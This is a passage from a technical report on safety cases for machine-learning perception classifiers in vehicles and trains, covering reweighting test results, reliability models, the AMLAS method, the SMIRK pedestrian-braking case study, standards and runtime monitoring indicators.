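This method, importance weighting, multiplies each test result by the condition's share in the field divided by its share in the tests. A test on tyre A gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56, and one on tyre B gets 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. A few heavily weighted tests now dominate the estimate, which makes it less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

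(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

If results varied equally on both tyres, the estimate from the 1,000 tests would be about as precise as one from 360 tests drawn from the field mix. But almost all the errors occur on tyre B, which had few tests, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 210 such tests, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If the team had run about 820 of its 1,000 tests on tyre B, the standard error would have been less than 0.3 points.

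Reweighting is valid only if the error rate on each tyre is the same in the field as in the tests. If the team tested tyre B new and customers drive on worn ones, using the right shares of A and B won't correct the estimate. When a team reweights by class, such as wet and dry, inputs within each class must look the same in both settings, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states explicitly. A team can't easily check this from unlabelled recordings. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that identifying the type of shift from such data is generally difficult or impossible.

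The tests must also include every condition that occurs in the field. Suppose 20 percent of customers fit tyre C, which nobody has tested, and 40 percent use each of tyres A and B. Tyres A and B contribute 0.84 percentage points to the field error rate. Tyre C could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, and its weight would be 0.2 ÷ 0, which is undefined. If the team leaves C out and rescales the other shares, it gets 1.05 percent again, whatever tyre C's error rate is.

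A new car model raises the same problem. Reweighting only by speed, surface and weather assumes that the car model makes no difference, which is what the safety case has to show.

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure rate in a condition as 1 ÷ (2 + t) after t tests without failure, then multiplies this by the condition's share of use. Tyre C, with 20% of use, would add 0.2 × 1/2, or 10 percentage points, to the estimated risk if untested, and 0.2 points after a hundred tests without failure. The rate of one half for an untested condition is a convention rather than a measurement, but it lets a reviewer see at once where tests are missing.

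### The reliability assessment model

In 2021, Zhao and co-authors proposed a model that combines the operational profile with tests of small variations around recorded inputs. Dong and colleagues, who include Zhao, extended it to images and robots. The model estimates the probability, λ, that the classifier gets the next random input wrong:

λ = sum over all cells of Opᵢ × λᵢ

A cell is a small region of the input space. Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate there. The simplest example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input consists of just two numbers between 0 and 1. The method has four steps:

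1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. In the example, the closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the team used 62,500 square cells with sides of 0.004.
2. Estimate the operational profile. The team used kernel density estimation, which places a small hill over each recorded input and adds the hills together. A cell near many recordings gets a high probability. This step needs no labels.
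3. Estimate the error rate in each cell. The team takes the correct label from recordings in the cell, runs the classifier on random inputs from the same cell and counts the errors. If a cell contains recordings with conflicting labels, the model sets its error rate to 100 percent.
4. Multiply each error rate by the cell's probability, add the results, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound.

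If a cell contains no recordings, the team doesn't know its correct label, so the model treats the classifier's most common output in that cell as correct. Suppose the classifier gives the same wrong label to 90 percent of a cell's inputs. The model then counts that label as correct and estimates an error rate of 10 percent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this step relies on a strong assumption when a classifier fails often in some regions. New field conditions are likely to fall into cells without recordings, so the model is least reliable for the inputs that matter most to a robustness claim.

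The table compares the model's estimates with ordinary test error on three data sets of this simple kind.

| Data set | Test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, the weighted estimate is higher than the unweighted one because the classifier makes its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are most common.

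The gap between the first and last columns is more worrying. If the test data follow the operational profile, both columns estimate the same probability, yet for the sparse data they differ almost tenfold. The vote may be hiding errors in cells without recordings, which would also explain why the gap is much smaller for the dense data. Dong and colleagues instead attribute the low estimates to the classifiers' robustness. A reviewer should ask for labels in a random sample of the empty cells to help decide between the two explanations.

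The stated uncertainty also needs checking. For the Siemens example, the published upper bound at 97.5 percent confidence is 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. This matches the paper's formula only if the values it lists as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the formula gives a bound of 0.88 percent.

Images have far too many possible cells to test every one. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images with an autoencoder, estimate the profile from the compressed versions, and test random variations around a sample of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, an ordinary classifier had a test error of 8.5 percent but an estimated failure rate of 31.5 percent. Training on adversarial examples raised the test error to 16.3 percent but lowered the estimated failure rate to 9.7 percent.

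Which version would do better in use depends on how real inputs vary. The model treats all variations within a cell as equally likely, so each pixel changes at random and independently of its neighbours, but a dirty lens or low sun changes whole areas of an image together. If inputs in the field contain little pixel noise, the estimate could rank the wrong classifier higher.

Two case studies applied the model to robots whose object detectors locate and classify objects. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage. Adversarial training lowered its estimated rate of misclassification, but also lowered its mAP on test images from 91.7 to 85.4 percent. The other was a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its mAP from 98.8 to 80.1 percent, and its score for one-way signs from 99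 to 52 percent. The researchers conclude that a loss of accuracy this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

In the wheeled-robot case study, the estimates stabilized as the team sampled more regions. This suggests that the team had sampled enough of the recorded images, but not that those images represented the robot's future surroundings. Dong and colleagues note that training data often contain equal numbers of each class and so don't follow the operational profile. They also find it hard to justify treating the cells' error rates as independent, and their version for images ignores uncertainty in the profile. The model covers only classification, so a safety case for a detector needs separate evidence about location, timing and tracking.

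### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling field data is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from a classifier's outputs alone. The simplest method averages its confidence scores. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of the inputs it scores at 0.9, and likewise at every other score, its average confidence equals its accuracy. A shift can break this relation. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that a network can be wrong with high confidence, so its raw scores can't be used to detect failures. For the overconfident network in the windscreen study by Wolf and colleagues, average confidence would have understated the loss in accuracy.

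*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a confidence-based method, AC, with one called POT, which uses the class frequencies in the training data as a fixed reference. POT was less sensitive to changes in the mix of classes that the detector predicted, and most of its estimates were within 0.1 (10 percentage points) of the true error rate. That may be accurate enough to detect that a detector has become much worse, but it can't support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000, or even 1 in 100.

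Another approach uses known recognition rates to work out how common each class is in the field. Take the road-grip classifier, which recognises slip 92 percent of the time and grip 98 percent of the time, and suppose it outputs "slip" for 10 percent of field windows. If s is the true share of slippery windows, then

0.92 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s) = 0.10

This gives s = 8.9 percent. The classifier would be right on 97.5 percent of all windows and miss a slippery road in only 0.7 percent of them.

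Now suppose that, with new tyres, the classifier recognises only 50 percent of slippery windows. It would also output "slip" for 10 percent of windows if 16.7 percent of them were slippery. It would then be right for only 90 percent of windows and miss a slippery road in 8.3 percent, almost twelve times as many as in the first case. The share of "slip" outputs is the same in both cases, so the team can't tell from it which case applies.

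Better algorithms can't entirely remove the problem of estimating a failure rate without labels, because a concept shift can make a classifier's outputs wrong without changing its inputs or outputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. A team may be justified in using methods without labels if it has verified the type of shift. If the shift could be of any kind, the team needs a labelled sample from the field.

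These estimates are still useful for deciding which recordings to label first. A sudden drop in estimated accuracy is a good reason to investigate, but a steady estimate isn't evidence that the classifier still works. To measure the error rate, the team also needs to label some randomly chosen recordings, because labeling only the suspicious ones would overstate it.

### Whether such numbers are attainable

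Critics doubt that anyone can give a meaningful failure rate for a classifier with inputs as complex as camera images, partly because it would take so many tests. Supporting a limit of 1 failure in 100 million would take 300 million independent tests without a failure, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work arguing that road testing alone can't demonstrate the reliability of self-driving cars. Critics also object that nobody knows the operational profile, which is how often each possible street scene occurs. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible than worst-case proofs for complex systems, but notes that they can miss rare events.

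*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* concedes that describing such a profile seems impossible at first sight. It proposes that engineers specify the frequency of each value of a factor, such as strong wind or heavy rain, and describe the main dependencies between factors with simple functions. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. In the author's earlier experiments, even a rough profile gave better results than choosing tests to cover combinations. This is a good reason to use a profile, but it doesn't show that the resulting estimate is accurate enough for a safety case. Ideally, engineers would keep dividing conditions until the failure rate is about the same throughout each group, but the author admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically.

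Lower demands on each classifier could make the number of tests manageable. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose this for driverless freight trains that must detect obstacles on the track, in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They group images by how the network processes them internally and estimate how often each group occurs. To estimate the rate of dangerous errors, they add up the probabilities of the groups in which the network misses an obstacle, plus the probability of meeting a group that hasn't appeared yet. Counting unknown groups as failures is much more cautious than letting the classifier vote on the correct label.

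They calculate that an error rate of about 4 percent per network can be enough, provided the estimate is precise to about 0.1 percentage points. Their design has three units with two detection channels each, and the train treats the track as clear only if all three units agree. If the six channels failed independently, they would all miss the same obstacle with probability

0.04⁶ ≈ 4 in a billion

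By their analysis, this design could keep hazardous failures below one per 10 million hours at speeds of up to 120 km/h, even with only cameras as sensors.

This is a convincing reply to the objection about the number of tests, but it depends heavily on the channels failing independently. Suppose that in 1 encounter out of 1,000, the obstacle is of a kind missing from every network's training data, and all six channels fail to detect it. The combined failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, about 240,000 times the calculated figure. Peleska and colleagues expect the system to detect common causes such as a sandstorm, because the signals from both sensors degrade at nearly the same time. An unfamiliar obstacle in clear weather would not degrade the signals, so the system would not detect the problem this way.

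A team can test for independence by running the channels on the same field recordings and counting the obstacles that two of them both miss. If each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles, two independent channels should both miss about 16 in 10,000. If they both miss 200, the team can't multiply their error rates, even if it has measured each one precisely.

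## Writing and reviewing the argument

Test results become part of a safety case only when engineers state which claim each result supports, and why. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a University of York method for doing this with learned components. Each of the method's six stages ends with a GSN argument template, which engineers complete with their own claims and evidence.

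1. Scoping: the engineers take the safety requirements for the whole system, decide which of them the learned component must meet, and describe the system and its environment.
2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
3. Data: they specify what the data must contain, collect the data, and check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
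4. Learning: they train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the chosen model, and may also prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. Deployment: the engineers install the model on its intended hardware, connect it to the sensors and test the whole system.

AMLAS uses three separate data sets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and compare the candidates on the internal test data. They don't see the verification data, which the verification team uses only when the developers consider a model ready for release. If developers could see the verification data, they could train the model to pass the particular samples it had failed without fixing the underlying weakness. The verification team looks for realistic cases that might break the model, such as fog combined with low light. As with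 tests chosen for coverage, the pass rate on such a set doesn't estimate the failure rate in the field.

### Where AMLAS deals with changed conditions

In stage 2, the team has to write at least one robustness requirement, covering inputs that are similar but not identical to the training data. Stage 5 tests each of these requirements and includes a claim that the test platform is representative enough of the platform in use, but Hawkins and colleagues leave the argument for that claim to the user.

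The later journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), adds a log of deployment assumptions to stage 6, covering computing hardware, sensor types and software libraries. The team must then show that the safety requirements are still met despite any departure from these assumptions. A new vehicle variant belongs in this log as well as in the robustness requirements.

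The worked example in the journal version, a stop sign detector, shows how easily a team can overlook the vehicle itself. Its robustness requirement covers rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and hidden or damaged signs, but no property of the car. One data requirement is that the images must represent those from the vehicle's own camera. Images from a different camera are accepted because that camera's performance is "comparable" and its resolution identical.

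Readers will copy this example, although it only illustrates a safety case. The CamShift detectors lost accuracy even between cameras with identical lenses, so matching resolution is weak evidence. The example's images also come from Germany, while the car will drive in Britain. Paterson and colleagues would remove images of signs that don't occur on British roads, but that check wouldn't reveal that most German signs stand on the right of the road and most British ones on the left.

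### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to it and published the software, data and complete safety case. When the simulated radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the monitor, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The car brakes if the first network detects a pedestrian and the detection passes both the monitor and a few plausibility rules.

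The team chose a narrow ODD: a single-lane rural asphalt road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed. One robustness requirement is that the detector must perform as required in every situation the car may meet within this ODD. Others are that it must do so whatever the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose. A data requirement is that the camera position in every sample must represent the position on the car.

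The team put each of eight simulated people through 616 scenarios, which gives 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. In 560 of the 616, the person crosses the road, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, from the left or the right. In the other 56, the person walks or runs along the road. Another 100 scenarios contain simple shapes, such as cones, for which the car shouldn't brake.

The team split the data by appearance, so that no person is in more than one set. The development data contain two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the internal test data contain another man and woman dressed in similar styles. The verification data contain a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This split is similar to leaving a vehicle out of training, except that all three sets use the same simulator, car and camera.

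The table shows the published verification results, with and without the monitor.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

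The system cannot meet the third limit without the monitor, but with the monitor it breaks the fourth. Borg and colleagues still report that it met all the requirements. Their specification requires 99 percent of sequences to pass, so at most 1 percent may fail, but their results table uses a limit of 3 percent.

The published counts also show that the monitor raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. If he appears as often as the businesswoman in the same scenarios, the verification data contain about 29,000 images of him at that range, and the system missed him in about 9 percent of them, over the 7 percent limit. The system missed children in only 0.8 percent of images at that range, although the paper singles them out as the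 most troublesome group.

The monitor presumably rejected the worker because he was dressed unlike anyone in the development data. It added only 21 misses on the internal test data, where people wore familiar kinds of clothes. Splitting the data by appearance therefore exposed a weakness that internal testing had not. The weakness may matter less for the car than for the detector. In tests of the whole system, the car braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the worker. It hit the pedestrian in two of the others, in which the person started 15 or 20 metres away.

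### Moving the camera to another car

The top claim of an AMLAS safety case applies only to the system as defined in its system description. SMIRK's description specifies the simulated car, an Audi A4, and its camera, so the claim does not cover the same camera on another car. To extend the claim, a manufacturer would have to change the description and then check every part of the argument that supports the claim.

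| Claim in the SMIRK case | On another car | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The data match the camera's position | False | The images show the view from the old position |
| The data include every angle from which the camera can see an upright pedestrian | Unsupported | A new height or tilt creates new views |
| The detector meets its limits throughout the ODD | Unsupported | The roads, weather and people are the same, but the test images aren't |
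| The detector places pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position | Unsupported | From a lower camera, a person at the same distance appears elsewhere in the image |
| The monitor rejects shapes but accepts pedestrians | Unsupported | The team set its threshold on images from the old position |
| Four seconds are enough to react | To be recalculated | The braking distance depends on the car |
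| The old images carry correct labels | Still true | The simulator generated the labels |

The third row describes the most dangerous case. Borg and colleagues define the ODD by roads, speed, weather and people, so a reviewer who checks only the ODD would find that nothing has changed.

The data requirement in the first row would reveal the change before anyone runs a test, but it requires only that the position be "representative". Hawkins and colleagues give an example of a similar rule, meant to exclude images from very high or low viewpoints, such as aerial images. For a change of car, the requirement needs tolerances, such as 5 centimetres in height and 1 degree in tilt, and sensitivity tests to justify them.

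### A model sub-argument for one vehicle variant

The sub-argument below is for an invented tyre-noise classifier that a manufacturer wants to install in a new vehicle variant, V. The dangerous error is again outputting "dry" on a wet road.

- Goal: on variant V, the classifier outputs "dry" on fewer than 1 percent of wet stretches of road within its ODD.
- Context: the build specification of V, its approved tyres, the ODD and the exact software version.
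- Strategy: measure the error rate on V, and argue separately over each difference from the training vehicles that these measurements don't cover.
- Sub-goal 1: the engineers have found the differences that matter. Evidence: the comparison of development, test and field, two-sample tests on recordings from V, and an explanation for every anomaly in the field drives.
- Sub-goal 2: V meets the limit in tests. Evidence: 299 independent wet stretches, drawn in the proportions that owners of V will meet, without a false "dry", and a table of results by tyre, surface and speed.
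- Sub-goal 3: the production software gives the same outputs as the tested software. Evidence: a label-by-label comparison on V's own computer.
- Sub-goal 4: the car switches the classifier off outside the tested conditions. Evidence: tests of the checks on variant code, speed and temperature.
- Assumption 1: owners fit approved tyres, or tyres that are no harder for the classifier.
- Assumption 2: customers' cars sound like the test cars, despite ageing and small differences in assembly.
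- Justification: an analysis of the stability and traction controls shows that they can tolerate a false "dry" on 1 percent of wet stretches.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent requires 299 independent tests without a failure, and an hour on one wet motorway counts as one test.

A sceptic should attack assumption 2 early, because all 299 stretches could come from two cars. If the classifier fails on one car in ten because of how the factory mounted the microphone, two randomly chosen cars will both be free of the defect 81 percent of the time. Ruling out a defect this common takes 29 cars, by the calculation used earlier for car models. A manufacturer that can't test that many could measure how much the mounting varies in production and test the classifier at the extremes. Old cars need testing too, because the wheel-arch liner ages.

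Assumption 1 is even weaker, because nothing in the car enforces it. The team can test the worst replacement tyres it can find. If the classifier fails on them, the team has to either limit how far the controls act on a "dry" output or drop the goal.

Another objection arises if the team changes the classifier after a failure partway through the tests. Suppose the classifier outputs "dry" on wet stretch number 120, and the team retrains it and carries on from 121. The first 120 results then belong to a different classifier, and stretch 120 has become development data. The team has to start again with new stretches, unless it planned from the outset for a larger test that permits some failures and keeps the classifier unchanged.

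The manufacturer may in turn object that the sub-argument leaves out years of good results from its other cars. The Bayesian method could include those results, but only by assuming the robustness that the sub-argument is supposed to prove.

### Four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for a learned component into four categories:

- direct measurement of the failure rate, as in the 299 stretches;
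- evaluation of the model's weaknesses, such as how its errors are distributed, which conditions trigger them and how it responds to disturbed inputs;
- measures in operation, such as monitors, plausibility checks and redundant sensors, judged by the share of dangerous errors that they catch;
- measures in design, such as a narrower ODD, better training data or a more suitable learning method.

None of these is usually enough alone. Direct measurement can't sample all the conditions, and a study of weaknesses doesn't give a failure rate. Design measures need results from the first two categories to show that they worked. Burton aims to combine the categories so that the remaining "leap of faith" from evidence to claim is as small as possible.

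A measure used in operation can also create errors. Within 80 metres, SMIRK's monitor removed 307 of the detector's 330 false detections (93 percent), but it caused the system to miss more pedestrians. The safety case has to report both effects.

Several items of evidence are worth much less if they share a flaw. Suppose a reviewer gives even odds that a classifier is good enough for V. A good classifier always passes a certain test, and a bad one passes 20 percent of the time. One pass raises the reviewer's confidence to

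0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83 percent

A second, independent test with the same properties raises it to 96 percent. If the second test uses the same recordings and has the same blind spot, confidence stays at 83 percent. Now suppose there are many tests, and 10 percent of bad classifiers pass all of them because none of the recordings includes worn tyres. However many tests agree, confidence can't exceed

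0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91 percent

Burton and colleagues warn that a test set is likely to share the biases of the training data. Lenses, image filters and buffering can also differ between the training environment and the vehicle, and a network may come to depend on hidden features of the training environment. SMIRK's internal tests, verification and system tests all use the same simulator, so their agreement is not evidence of how SMIRK would perform with real pedestrians. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

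Looking inside the network can provide a different kind of evidence. Burton and colleagues trained a network to recognise pedestrians and picked out ten of its internal feature maps that respond to the lower body. On 383 test images, these maps were active for 80 to 85 percent of people whose legs were visible, but for only 5 to 25 percent when the researchers masked the lower half. Counting missed pedestrians wouldn't reveal this dependence. But the researchers chose these maps because they respond to legs, so the result doesn't show how strongly the network's final decision depends on them.

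For variant V, a good combination of evidence might be test drives in V, recordings that an outside laboratory makes with its own microphones, and a physical analysis of how the wheel housing alters the sound. These could each be wrong, but probably for different reasons.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, calls for manufacturers to find the conditions that could trigger a hazard, test the system in known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Each safety goal needs an acceptance criterion and validation targets, which are measurable values that help to show that the criterion is met. Borg and colleagues point out that the manufacturer decides how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

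ISO/PAS 8800 followed in 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 adds to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 by addressing the risk from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI elements of road vehicles. The specification covers assurance arguments, data and system architecture.

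UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American organisation UL, reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case containing claims, argument and evidence, which an independent assessor must assess. It doesn't set a minimum level of performance for the product.

None of the three documents specifies how many cars a manufacturer must test, or how much accuracy a classifier may lose when it is used on another model. Stating that a product conforms to them therefore can't replace the sub-argument for V.

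### Comparison with driverless trains

The German project safe.trAIn developed a safety argument for driverless trains that use learned components to detect obstacles. According to Thomas and Conrad, the argument rests on five pillars: development processes suited to perception, unconventional forms of redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. These pillars overlap with Burton's categories, but redundancy has a larger role than in SMIRK. Thomas and Conrad think a single learned component cannot achieve high enough integrity for most safety-critical uses. They would combine the component with conventional software, dissimilar networks, or checks against maps and positioning data.

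The project considers a 1 percent probability of failure on demand appropriate, where a demand is any occasion when the system has to act. That figure is less lax than it may seem, because human drivers are a weak benchmark. Thomas and Conrad cite research suggesting that train drivers can avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because trains take so long to stop.

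A limit on failures per demand is easier to relate to accidents than SMIRK's limit on misses, which is 7 percent of images. A detector that misses pedestrians in 2 percent of images could see every pedestrian in time if the misses are scattered, or overlook one pedestrian in fifty completely if they come in runs. SMIRK's misses come in runs. With the monitor, the system missed pedestrians in 2 percent of images within 80 metres. If those misses were scattered, about 0.4 percent of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but the observed figure was 2.3 percent. One likely reason is SMIRK's rule that the monitor keeps rejecting any object it has already rejected.

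Thomas and Conrad also recommend dividing the ODD into many small domains, called micro-ODDs, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. If vehicle features help to define these domains, a new vehicle variant shows up in the safety case as a set of domains without evidence. The variant doesn't show up if only track and weather define the domains, just as a new car doesn't show up in SMIRK's ODD.

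### Questions for a reviewer

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate "validator" role for a government body or accredited third party, which checks whether a safety case is complete and consistent and whether its evidence is authentic. The paper is mainly about generative AI, but a vehicle classifier needs the same scrutiny, much of which is arithmetic.

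| Question | Fault it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the limit in the test match the requirement? | A limit that has quietly become easier | SMIRK's 3 percent instead of 1 |
| Does every group meet the limit? | An average that hides a weak group | SMIRK's construction worker |
| Does a good score guarantee the requirement? | A metric that permits forbidden failures | The AMLAS stop-sign detector |
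| Can this many tests give the stated coverage? | Overstated coverage | SMIRK's 25 system scenarios |
| What does the denominator include? | A distorted rate | SMIRK's share of pedestrians found |
| Would the result differ if the claim were false? | Evidence that can't fail | A camera described as "comparable" |
| Did anyone change the classifier after seeing the results? | Test data that have become development data | Variant V, retrained after stretch 120 |

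The AMLAS stop-sign detector must find signs in 95 percent of frames. Paterson and colleagues translate this and two other requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. But a detector that finds 90 percent of the signs with no false alarms scores 0.90, so it meets the translated requirement and fails the original one. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a team must justify the threshold, and this calculation shows that 0.90 is too low.

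Borg and colleagues write that their 25 pedestrian scenarios cover every pair of values, but the published list covers only 21 of the 30 pairs formed by its six people and five walking directions. Each scenario can cover only one of these pairs, so 25 scenarios could not cover them all. Only the businesswoman heads straight towards the car, in a single scenario.

The paper calculates the share of pedestrians detected by dividing by all images within 80 metres, including 5,880 without a pedestrian. Dividing only by the images that contain one raises the result from 94.4 to 98.0 percent, so the mistake made SMIRK look worse than it was. The same mistake lowered the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 3.4 to 3.2 percent, which made SMIRK look slightly better.

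Outsiders can find these faults because the SMIRK team published its requirements, counts and scenarios. But they can't recalculate the tyre-noise safety case from its paper. A manufacturer may have good reasons not to publish such details, but its reviewer needs them.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

Some researchers want the safety case to state how confident a reader should be in its top claim. Thomas and Conrad favour managing uncertainty explicitly, because many arguments in a safety case aren't simply right or wrong. They point to methods by Burton and Herd and by Idmessaoud and colleagues. An assessor typically gives each sub-goal or item of evidence a number, and a rule combines these into one number for the whole argument.

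Critics reply that the result depends too much on the rule for combining confidence. Suppose the claim about V needs five sub-goals, and the assessor is 95 percent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. If the same underlying doubt accounts for all of them, it is 95 percent. If the assessor doesn't know how the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. Multiplication also gives a lower figure when the argument is more detailed. An engineer who splits the same argument into ten sub-goals, each again rated at 95 percent, gets about 60 percent for the same classifier and the same tests.

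Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that the methods can produce implausible results. They found little evidence that safety engineers would get trustworthy answers from the methods, because the inventors had mostly offered illustrative examples instead of experiments.

Refusing to use numbers is risky too, because a reader may then mistake the confidence level of a statistical test for confidence in the claim. Suppose an assessor would be 95 percent confident in the goal for V if the test drives represented its use in the field, but thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that they do. The evidence then guarantees a confidence of only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 percent, and more drives of the same kind cannot raise this guaranteed minimum above 80 percent.

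An assessor's confidence percentages are useful for comparing how doubtful different parts of the argument are. If the assessor is 60 percent confident in the tyre assumption and more than 90 percent confident in everything else, the next tests should be on tyres. The percentages are a poor basis for accepting or rejecting the case, because two careful assessors could reach 77 and 95 percent from the same evidence.

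## Keeping the claim valid after release and on new vehicles

A reviewer accepts a safety case for a particular classifier, car and set of conditions. After release, owners fit different tyres, microphones age, and the manufacturer updates the software or installs the classifier in another car model. Any of these changes can make the robustness claim false. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), standards require manufacturers to have a way of keeping risk acceptable during field operation, so the safety case needs to be kept up to date too.

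### Turning assumptions into monitors

A monitor checks during use whether a condition the safety case relies on still holds. Picardi and colleagues decide how the system could detect each change that would invalidate the safety case.

Some conditions can be measured directly. If tests show how a road-sign classifier's accuracy falls in fog, a simple moisture sensor can detect when the car leaves the tested range. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, worked out such limits for a self-parking car's object detector. They traced possible collisions to conditions such as fog, rain and light, and defined measurable bands for each, such as visibility of 60 to 244 metres. During use, a network of linked probabilities uses the measurements to estimate how well the detector is working.

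An algorithm also learned the limits of the operational design domain from simulated drives, and a reviewer should check them by hand. As printed, two of the learned rules conflict. For the same light and fog, at 60 km/h in light rain, one rule puts the car inside the domain and the other puts it outside.

Disagreement between sensors is another warning sign. Picardi and colleagues describe a farming drone with a six-channel camera. During development, when channels 1, 3 and 4 give a certain result, channel 2 agrees 98 percent of the time. If that rate still held in operation, eight or more disagreements in 100 independent cases would occur only about once in a thousand times, so seeing that many would justify an investigation. But agreement doesn't show that the sensors are right, since new tyres could mislead all the microphones in the same way.

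A monitor can also look for outputs that are physically impossible or very unlikely, such as a pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames, or a 30 mph sign when satellite positioning puts the car on a British motorway. Finally, it can count how often the classifier reports each class. If the safety case assumes that the car meets a certain object once every 10 hours, 20 detections in 100 hours would be suspicious. They could mean that the object has become more common or that the classifier has started to report it where it isn't present.

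The table applies these ideas to the invented tyre-noise classifier on variant V.

| Assumption | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Owners fit approved tyres | Garage records, and the sound on dry roads | Unapproved tyres that sound normal on dry roads |
| Customers' cars sound like the test cars | Comparison between wheels and between cars | Ageing that affects every wheel and car alike |
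| Wet roads are as common as in the tests | Share of "not dry" outputs compared with weather records | Errors in both directions that cancel out |
| The car runs the tested software | Version check when the car starts | A change in the microphone or its mounting |

### Safety performance indicators

A monitor's readings become useful to the safety case when engineers tie them to a claim and set a threshold. UL 4600 calls such a measure a safety performance indicator, or SPI. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that an SPI compares a measured value with a threshold, and that crossing the threshold means the associated claim no longer holds. A change in an ordinary performance indicator, such as average accuracy, need not invalidate a claim.

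Lagging SPIs count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading SPIs give earlier warning, such as a rise in low-confidence outputs. For variant V, a lagging SPI could be the share of wet stretches on which the classifier outputs "dry", with a threshold of 1 percent. A leading SPI could be the share of sounds unusually far from the training data. The United Nations' approach to approving automated vehicles also includes monitoring in service. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says this monitoring should give an early indication when a system responds differently from the one that passed approval.

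The threshold needs a sample size. If V's true error rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit, about 8 percent of samples of 200 wet stretches will still exceed 1 percent by chance. A team that reacts to every such result will investigate many faults that don't exist.

The lagging SPI also needs correct answers, which customers' cars don't supply. The manufacturer could fit a few of these cars with an optical road sensor like the one that labelled the road-grip data. Salako and Muhammad say a log should record each decision, the software version, the inputs at that moment and the operating conditions, so that decisions can be checked later. They warn that an intervention can destroy the evidence. If a monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, that doesn't show the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on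 their model of the other road users.

### How out-of-distribution detection works

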